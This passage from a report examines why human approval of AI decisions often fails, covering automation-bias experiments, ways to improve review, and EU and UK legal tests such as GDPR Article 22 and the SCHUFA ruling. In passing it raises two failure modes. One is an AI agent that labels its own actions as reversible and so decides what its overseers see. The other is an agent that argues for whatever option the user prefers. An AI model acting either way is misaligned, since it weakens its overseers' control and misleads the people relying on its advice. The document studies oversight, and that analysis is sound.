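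The companies acknowledge some of the danger. In a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, OpenAI warns that people could become "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to the company's internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as the automation index.

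An earlier outside review shows how little the public may learn from such arrangements. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Pistillo and colleagues add that the review omitted a planned check on how much computing power went to safety.

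A company's catch rate on reserved decisions should be easier to publish, because a percentage can be reported without revealing what the proposals contained. Outside evaluators could keep the test items and the baseline from year to year, so the company could not quietly change either.

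## Which changes to the review process work

When a bank's officers start to miss more seeded flaws, reminding them to check is easy but may achieve nothing. In the second flight experiment in Skitka's report to NASA, half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the automated aid. This made no detectable difference to how many wrong instructions they followed.

A remedy is more likely to work if it addresses the reason people miss errors:

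| Change | Cause it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | The AI's answer becomes the starting point | Tested, mixed results |
| Explanations | Checking takes too much effort | Tested, help when they are easy to check |
| Accountability or pay for accuracy | Approvers gain little from checking | Tested, mixed results |
| Fewer approvals and more time | Overload | Indirect only |
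| Second reviewer who sees the same AI output | One person overlooks things | Tested, no benefit found |
| Second reviewer who does not see it | The same proposal sways both reviewers | Proposed |
| Best case for each option | The AI argues for only one side | Proposed |

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An approver who sees the AI's answer first may never form her own. A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts quick judgements at the moment of decision, for example with a checklist or a required pause. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, and warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse.

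In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested forcing functions on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In the simple designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, sometimes with a confidence score. In the forcing designs, participants either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

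| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. But overall accuracy barely changed, so participants must have used right suggestions less too. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants chose correctly about 72 per cent of the time with the simple designs and 67 per cent with the forcing designs. If both effects stayed the same size, forcing functions would help only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the AI was wrong 5 per cent of the time, they would lower accuracy by almost 4 percentage points. These estimates are rough, because the loss on right suggestions is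 calculated from rounded averages and could be smaller.

Participants also found the forcing functions more complex. People who liked and trusted a design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong, so a staff survey could lead a bank to drop a design that works. On the full task, forcing functions clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking, but people who don't enjoy it improved about as much at spotting the ingredient to remove.

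Having people answer before they saw the AI's answer worked no better than making them wait for it or click to see it, and later evidence is mostly discouraging. Answering first did not help the doctors who classified heart sounds. The physicians who consulted CORA also answered first, but they often gave up correct answers. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent opposed them and, by implication, about 7 per cent of the time when it agreed. Of these three studies, only the heart-sound experiment compared answering first with seeing the AI's answer first. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better decisions when they answered first.

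This may be partly because the errors were easy to see. The simulated AI in the meal experiment erred by overlooking an ingredient visible on the plate. A doctor who hears a faint murmur has no such proof, and may doubt her own hearing when the AI disagrees.

When the approver and the AI disagree, an organisation could send the case to another person instead of asking the approver to revise, so that she could not change a right answer to a wrong one. None of these experiments tested that. Either way, she has to decide every case unaided, so the AI saves her little time.

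### Explanations that are easy to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations often fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task alone. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, much like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

They tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route:

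| How the AI's route appeared | Effect on following wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Highlighted, small or medium maze | No clear reduction |
| Highlighted, large maze | Reduction |
| Written out as a list of directions | No clear reduction |
| Highlighted, large maze, in a new colour after crossing a wall | Nobody followed a wrong suggestion |

The last result comes from only 15 people, but it fits the pattern. Spotting a line that crosses a wall is much faster than solving a large maze. Written directions save little effort because the reader has to trace every step.

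The highlighted route reliably exposed the AI's errors, because whenever the AI was wrong, its route had to pass through a wall. Few workplace explanations do this. A credit model can accurately list the three factors behind a refusal and still be wrong about the applicant. Showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray a biased model had used did little to help them.

It may be more useful to give approvers evidence they can check without the AI. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a case from the trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan. The patient's blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested a different disease, ALS, and cited an electrical muscle test that the doctors had never received. A doctor could discover this by reading the case notes, without knowing how the model worked. Similarly, a loan officer can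 check a link to an applicant's payslips more easily than a statement that his income is stable. But the link has to lead to the fact that settles the question, because CORA's citations sometimes seemed to support a wrong answer.

Showing reviewers ratings on several factors instead of one overall score may also help. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that users of an AI hiring tool benefited from seeing candidates rated this way.

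Confidence scores have a mixed record. They made no clear difference in the meal experiment, but accuracy ratings helped doctors in the larger trial of AI-trained physicians. Scores can direct attention to the right cases only if they are lower when the AI is wrong. Fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI was confident, so a high score on a wrong answer may discourage approvers from checking a case that needs it.

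### Accountability and training

An approver may also check too little because she feels the machine is responsible. In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid was there to take responsibility made more omission and commission errors. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer such errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

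The effect did not carry over to professional pilots in simulated flights. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Professionals may also gain less from being told that they are accountable.

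*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more favourable result from 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but this gap disappeared among students held accountable. However, BrainFacts reports that reminding the hiring tool's users that the final decision was theirs did not help.

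Paying for accuracy may work better than reminders. In one of the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and they followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. A bank could do the same for cases where it knows the right decision, such as those with seeded flaws. It would need to count false overrides as well as missed errors. But accountability can increase deference if officers get blamed for overriding the AI and not for following it.

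Training people about automation bias had a clearer effect on students. Skitka's second experiment gave 144 of them one of three kinds of training:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people tend to make these errors | 2.59 |

Students who learned about the aid's errors followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those given ordinary training. Learning about the errors did not help them notice events the aid failed to announce. A bank might therefore need a separate remedy for problems its model never flags, such as checking a random sample of unflagged accounts. The 20-hour course in Pakistan did not stop flawed advice from misleading doctors, but Bihorac points out that every doctor took it, so the trial cannot show how much it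 helped.

### Fewer approvals and protected time

Overloaded reviewers should have fewer actions to approve. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's study of AI agents, reports that 0.8 per cent of the agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, someone who oversees 1,000 actions a day would have to approve only eight if approval were limited to irreversible actions. With an hour for review, she could spend seven and a half minutes on each, compared with 3.6 seconds if she had to approve all 1,000.

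It is hard to decide which actions to reserve for human approval. In the part of its study that covered customers' own agents, Anthropic analysed actions one at a time and did not try to infer how each customer's whole system worked. But a series of reversible actions can add up to lasting harm, as when a bank's agent lowers thousands of credit limits in one night. If the agent labels its own actions as reversible or irreversible, it also determines what a person sees. A fixed rule, such as requiring approval for any payment above a certain amount, avoids that problem but will miss some unusual cases.

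The evidence for reserving approval for fewer decisions is indirect, since it comes from the studies of medical reminders and permission prompts. Anthropic's testers did badly even before they had seen many prompts, so showing fewer prompts would probably not be enough. Approvers also need time and information for the decisions that remain.

KIberblick reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues advise teams to decide which choices need a person's own judgement and to schedule time for them. Their trial did not test this advice. The closest tested equivalent is the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, which worked about as well as the other forcing functions. For an officer with 300 files a day, the waits would total two and a half hours, although she could read each file while she waited.

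Protected time also has to come with lower targets. The careful experts in the study by Ma and colleagues finished less work, so an employer who measures only completed work would rate them as the weaker staff.

### A second reviewer

Adding a second person made no detectable difference in Skitka's second experiment, which compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone. Both members of a pair had to monitor the same instruments and automated aid, although one of them, the co-pilot, also had to solve multiplication problems. Pairs missed about as many events and followed about as many wrong instructions as people working alone. Skitka relates this to *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. In a 1989 experiment, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at detecting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

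Two reviewers who see the same AI proposal are not independent even if both try hard. Suppose each of two loan officers misses 40 per cent of wrong recommendations. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, and together they would catch 84 per cent. More generally, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share that each officer misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If *ρ* is 1, they miss exactly the same errors and the second officer adds nothing.

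The AI's proposal can create that correlation. Suppose half of the wrong recommendations contain an obvious slip, which each officer misses 10 per cent of the time. The other half come with a convincing summary that leaves out a debt, and each officer misses 70 per cent of those. Each officer still misses 40 per cent overall, but both miss 1 per cent of the obvious errors and 49 per cent of the hidden ones. Together they miss 25 per cent of all wrong recommendations, so they catch 75 per cent instead of 84. In the formula, *ρ* is 0.375.

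The second officer would be more independent if she worked from the applicant's original documents without seeing the AI's recommendation or her colleague's decision. The two officers could still make some of the same mistakes, for example if a payslip was forged. Her review would take as long as deciding the case from scratch, so a bank might require it only for large loans and a random sample of the rest. Skitka's experiment is not evidence against this design, because both members of each pair saw the same aid.

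The bank also has to decide what happens when the reviewers disagree. Suppose its AI is wrong in 200 of 10,000 decisions and each officer wrongly rejects 1 per cent of correct recommendations. One officer would correct 120 errors and create 98. If either of two officers could reverse a recommendation, they would correct 150 errors but create about 195, assuming each officer's wrongful rejections were independent of the other's. Adding the second officer would therefore make decisions less accurate. Sending disagreements to a third person for a fuller check would avoid many of these new errors.

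### Changing what the AI presents

The most direct way to change the proposer is to remove the errors that mislead people. BrainFacts describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. The researchers then adjusted the model to give it fewer opportunities to mislead the clinicians. This works only when somebody can establish the right answer.

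According to IT之家, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that when a choice has several defensible answers, agents present the strongest case for each option or ask for the user's view first. They tested neither idea. KIberblick says users can already do much of this themselves by writing down which way they lean before they prompt the agent, then asking for the best argument against its recommendation. It also advises users to record which alternatives the agent suggested and which they checked themselves.

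Presenting both sides might not remove the agent's influence, because an agent that leans towards yield per hectare could still put that case first or argue it better. A fair test would randomly assign the agent's lean as before, have the agent present both cases to half of the analysts, and compare the two groups' flip rates. Presenting both sides could do harm when one answer is clearly right, because a capable model can write a persuasive case for a bad loan. It seems best suited to questions of value or method.

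Asking for the user's view first has the same weakness as other kinds of judging first. It also creates a new risk, because an agent that knows what the user prefers may argue for that option, and the user could mistake the agreement for independent support. Having the agent write the case for each option before it learns the user's view would reduce that risk.

### Giving the decision to the AI openly

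If approvers catch few errors and nothing improves their performance, an organisation can remove the approval step and let the AI decide within set limits. A bank might let its model approve loans under £1,000 while officers still handle larger loans and all refusals.

The main argument for abolishing ineffective approval is that it gives false reassurance. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* warns that human oversight can become "procedural theater", too superficial to work as a safeguard. Abolishing it also frees time for better checks. Approving 10,000 small loans at 20 seconds each takes about 55 hours. In the same time, officers could audit a random 300 for 11 minutes each. If the model's error rate rose from 2 to 6 per cent, and a full audit revealed every error, they would find about 18 errors in that sample instead of 6. That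 would be a clear warning of a problem that officers rushing through approvals might not notice.

But the audit would come after the money had gone out, whereas a working approval can stop a bad decision before it takes effect. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* explains that automation suits decisions for which a correct and comprehensive algorithm exists, but that no algorithm can anticipate every condition. Officers who no longer decide small loans may also lose the skill to decide them again. The Dane County trial showed that the machine is not always the better decision-maker.

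The protection the bank would give up depends on its approvers' catch rate. If seeded tests show that officers catch 5 per cent of errors, the bank would lose very little by abolishing their approval. If they catch 60 per cent, it would lose a substantial safeguard, and improving the process would make more sense. Delegation is also safer when mistakes are minor and reversible, so it is less risky for a £1,000 loan, which a bank can write off, than for an operation, which a hospital cannot undo.

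The other objection is that nobody would be accountable for an individual decision. That objection is weaker when the approver has no real control. A manager who sets the model's limits and can suspend it has more control over the results than an officer who signs 10,000 recommendations. But removing the approval step does not make that manager accountable unless the bank also names her as responsible and gives her the audit results.

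Applicants have a different interest in keeping a person involved. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* points out that forcing functions and explanations focus on the professional who uses the AI, and argues that the person affected also needs room to understand and question the decision. An appeal to someone with time to read the file and power to reverse the decision may protect an applicant better than a quick sign-off before the decision. Appeals help only applicants who know something went wrong and have time to complain, so the bank would still need to audit cases nobody appeals.

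Even under open delegation, a model's authority can grow without proper review. The bank might raise a £1,000 limit to £5,000 because the first year went well, without checking whether the model is equally accurate on larger loans. The bank could prevent this by making the model's authority expire each year unless the responsible manager reviews the audits and renews it.

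## How the law tests whether a human made the decision

European Union law restricts decisions that software makes about people by itself, so a bank there cannot simply let a model decide on its smaller loans, however well it audits the results. The restriction does not apply if an officer makes the decision with the software's help. Regulators and judges have therefore had to work out when a human has really decided.

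### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

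Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on how the word "solely" is read. A literal reading would let a bank avoid the article by having an officer click "approve" on every refusal. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) pointed out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that partly automated decisions carry many of the same risks of discrimination as fully automated ones, because people may follow a computer's advice blindly or use it to reduce their own responsibility.

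To close this loophole, the EU's data protection authorities wrote in guidelines revised in 2018 that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A loan officer does not meet this standard if her manager forbids overrides or if she cannot interpret the model's output.

The Dutch regulator proposed a stricter test in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the regulator's draft guidance would require reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. An officer with full authority to refuse would fail this test if she approved obvious mistakes.

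In August 2026 the same regulator fined Uber €824,990,000. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. *Automated decisions*, by the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated on the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber plans to appeal. According to a news report carried by Euronext, it denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

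If the regulator has the facts right, this was an easy case, because nobody reviewed the decisions. It would have been harder if an employee had signed each deactivation.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's highest court came closer to addressing that harder problem in a case about credit scores. SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group have.

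A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

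SCHUFA's answer meant that nobody had to explain the refusal to OQ. Under the GDPR, an organisation that makes an automated decision about a person must, on request, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the lender alone had made the decision, SCHUFA owed her no such explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected her request. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score itself could count as an automated decision.

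The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) went through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's score did, because software produced it from personal data.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

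The CJEU concluded that when a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, two companies could get around Article 22 by having one calculate the score as a mere preparatory step and the other act on it.

This did not outlaw credit scoring, since SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law provided a valid one, and it had already expressed serious doubts that it did.

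In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan, but the CJEU looked for whoever had real authority. The Wisconsin court in *State v. Loomis* had also tried to limit reliance on a score, but it gave weight to the judge's stated reasons, whereas the CJEU relied on how often the outcome followed the score.

### What would prove a determining role

The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks use SCHUFA's scores, as the law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, and did not investigate the practice itself. If the parties in a case dispute the facts, the obvious evidence would be the share of low scorers that a bank refuses.

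Like any other follow rate, that share does not show how often the score changed a decision. Two banks could refuse the same share of low scorers even if officers at one of them would have refused nearly all of those people without seeing the score.

Other evidence could distinguish the two banks:

- Lending rules, such as a cut-off below which officers may not lend
- Refusal rates for applicants just above and just below that cut-off
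- Decisions that officers made on a random sample of files without seeing the score
- Low scorers whom officers approved, and the reasons they gave

To show that its officers do more than follow the score, a bank could also report how often they catch deliberately planted flaws. Such records are much better evidence than an officer's assurance that she considered everything.

The test also makes SCHUFA's legal duties depend on its clients' behaviour. The same score could count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another, and SCHUFA may not know how much weight each bank gives it.

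The judgment does not settle what happens when a bank runs its own model and its own officer reviews each recommendation. The CJEU was concerned about a gap when one company calculates the score and another acts on it. A single bank would have all the information and be responsible for the whole process. The court's reasoning might still apply if the officer almost always followed the model, but the regulators' requirement that she have authority and competence is the more direct test.

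### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision results from profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can also make regulations specifying which cases count as having meaningful human involvement. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

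The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the test in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
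- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

She should do this for every decision, before it takes effect, and the organisation should record her involvement. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count either.

In one example from the draft, a manager reviews data from an automatic clocking-in system and then warns an employee about lateness. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but the example does not mention whether the manager ever decides against a warning. If she warns every employee the system flags, her review may have no effect.

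Under this guidance, a bank that let its model approve small loans and audited a random sample would be making solely automated decisions. That would usually be lawful in the UK, where the main restrictions concern sensitive data such as health records. The bank would have to tell applicants about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. In the EU, it would need one of Article 22's exceptions. British banks therefore have less legal reason to pay someone just to click "approve", but applicants bear more of the burden because they have to object after the decision.

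The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence the decision". An official who signs everything unread has had that opportunity, so those decisions don't count as entirely automated. This tests formal authority, whereas the "meaningful human involvement" standard is at least meant to test real authority.

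It is too early to know how well the main test works. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming that November.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 applies to individual decisions, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to the design of the systems behind them. It covers "high-risk" AI, which includes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many medical devices. As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

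- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

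The provision on automation bias is fairly weak, because it requires only that overseers can stay aware of the problem. Skitka's students and the doctors in Pakistan followed some wrong advice even after training.

Article 14 also has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But both start from the system's proposed match, so a convincing lookalike could mislead them both.

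These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates now depend on the type of system:

| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
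| AI covered by EU product safety law, such as in medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market by the relevant date above | Only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if its design does not change |

The exemption for existing systems is large. A company that sells a credit model to one bank in November 2027 can still sell the same model to other banks in 2029 without meeting Article 14, as long as the design stays the same.

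*Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) complains that nobody explains exactly how to provide a competent, trained and authorised overseer, or how to enforce the requirement. The complaint about providing an overseer is fair for now, since the standards are late. The complaint about enforcement goes too far, because the Act allows authorities to impose fines. But authorities will find it hard to decide who deserves a fine until there is an agreed way to show that oversight works.

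### Wrong assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions use personal data, has examined why oversight often fails. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists assumptions that organisations and lawmakers tend to make, with a case where each proved wrong. Four of them bear directly on the legal tests:

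| Assumption | Case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| If a person supervises, the decision is not automated | A police tool in Durham, England, that predicted reoffending | Officers frequently followed its recommendation |
| Staff can override the system | Polish job centres' software for sorting unemployed people | Advisers had too much work and too little training, and some managers prohibited overrides |
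| Staff want to catch errors | Australia's "Robodebt" system for recovering welfare payments | Targets rewarded the number of debt notices, not their accuracy |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments | Many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge unsafe recommendations |

The Polish advisers had formal authority to override the software, so checking their job descriptions would have revealed no problem. The Australian case is harder for the legal tests to handle because staff had the power and knowledge to stop a wrong debt notice, but their employer had given them a reason not to.

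The Durham example is weaker evidence. Officers may have followed the tool so often because they agreed with it, as judges in Dane County mostly agreed with recommendations they had not seen.

The EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation" where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation would treat the system as if it decided alone and design its oversight accordingly. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law. If courts adopted a similar presumption, a bank would have to prove that its officers influenced the decision, instead of an applicant having to prove that they did not. That would be fairer, because only the bank has the records.

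### Whether oversight rules do harm

Some critics think requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies then legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who checks the results. Without that person, the agency might have to defend the algorithm itself or stop using it.

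In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish focuses more on what happens to the human operator, whom she compares to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the company behind it. The EDPS quotes her observation that taking over at the last minute in an emergency "is something humans do not do well".

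One of the EDPS's examples fits Elish's argument, though not perfectly. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching television on her phone. Investigators blamed her distraction, but also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure she was supervising the car. Prosecutors charged her but not the company. She could have watched the road, so some of the blame was hers. A loan officer with 300 files to sign in a day has a better excuse, but the bank could still tell an applicant that a trained employee had approved the refusal.

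Green's claim about people's abilities is probably too broad. Many approvers catch few errors, but a minority of judges in the mid-Atlantic city made better decisions than the algorithm, and people improved on the AI when classifying birds. An agency that abolished review everywhere would lose its good reviewers too. Green's argument is strongest where tests show that reviewers catch few errors, or where nobody has tested them.

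Another reply is that a named person gives people someone to appeal to. OQ's case shows why this matters, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated her score and SCHUFA would not fully explain it. But this supports an appeal after the decision more than a hurried signature before it. To avoid the unfairness Elish describes, the organisation should also hold the managers who choose the system and set the workload responsible for its failures.

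Lawmakers could also require proof that oversight works, as Green proposes. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that the planned oversight is effective, and obtain public approval.

The GDPR already gives some basis for demanding such proof, because organisations must be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles. If a bank relies on human review, a regulator could ask how often its officers catch the system's errors and how often they override it when it is right. The ICO's draft calls only for a record of how the person was involved, and a bank might try to satisfy that with a log of signatures.

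If the law set a minimum catch rate, a bank could pass by planting only obvious flaws, so regulators or outside auditors would have to choose the test cases. Even then, the results would not show the AI's influence over choices with several defensible answers, such as which borrowers in difficulty should get more time to repay. For those choices, a regulator could ask for the flip rate on closed files.
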